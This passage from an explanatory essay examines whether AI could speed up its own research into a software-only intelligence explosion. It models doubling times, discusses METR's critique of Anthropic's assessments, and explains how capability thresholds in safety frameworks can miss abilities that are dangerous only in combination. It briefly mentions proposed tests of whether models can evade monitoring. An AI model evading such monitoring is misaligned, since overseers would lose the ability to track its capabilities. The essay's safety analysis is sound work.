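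Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic used internally.

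For growth to sustain itself, better AI has to speed up research at least as quickly as the remaining improvements become harder to find. If AI tools gave researchers only a one-time doubling in speed, that would not be enough, because progress would continue at double speed without accelerating further.

We can make this condition precise. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, that the supply of computer chips stays fixed, and that research speeds up in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast. The time for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/*r* − 1) times the time for the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

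| *r* | Time for each further doubling | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 12 years | 82 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter than the last | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |

The threshold is at *r* = 1. Above it, software would improve faster and faster without any new chips, until it reached a physical limit. Researchers call this a software-only intelligence explosion. But the first three doublings would take about 22, 18 and 16 months in the three cases, so it would be hard to tell from early progress which side of the threshold we were on. The assumptions also favour acceleration. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and without enough, better software won't speed up research in proportion.

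The available data leave *r* very uncertain. Suppose total research effort quadrupled in a year, which is two doublings. Then *r* would be about 0.8 if software became three times as efficient that year, and about 1.7 if it became ten times as efficient. Epoch AI's range for software progress includes both rates.

Another difficulty is that some algorithms help much more when a company trains larger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Part of the past gain from such a method came from growth in computing power and wouldn't continue if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months and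 training runs don't grow much between measurements. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether an explosion is likely.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Companies also use the word *threshold* for a level of ability at which they have promised to act, whether or not ability rises abruptly at that level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that developers name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical skills to build and use biological or chemical weapons, and link test results to decisions about developing and releasing a model. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

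It's harder to set a threshold for AI research. Anthropic's policy has one for "dramatic acceleration", and Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the October assessment and thought the company had already crossed that threshold. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model's abilities, but METR thought the small sample and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence. METR also thought the report overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

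Tests of separate abilities can miss an effect that requires several of them together. Suppose a dangerous project needs planning, technical knowledge, persistence and the ability to recover from mistakes, and the chance of success is the product of a model's reliability at each. If all four rise from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance of success more than triples, from 13% to 41%. A company that had promised to act when any one of them reached 0.9 would do nothing. The effect would be even more abrupt if three abilities were already high and the fourth was missing, since adding the fourth could raise the chance of success from zero to a high level.

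Testers can reduce this problem by simulating the whole project, as in the exercise with novices. But the result applies only to the system they tested. If someone later adds lasting memory, better tools or a team of other agents, the new system may be able to do things the tested one couldn't, even though nobody has trained a new model. Companies also have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Pachocki expects new abilities and warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

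He proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their systems better. Developers could set a limit on loss without listing the dangers, but that limit alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic and OpenAI also split text into tokens differently, so the same loss wouldn't mean the same thing at both companies. Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI performs. These measures cover more than loss does, but companies would also have to retest the complete system whenever they changed a part, to catch abilities that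 are dangerous only in combination.
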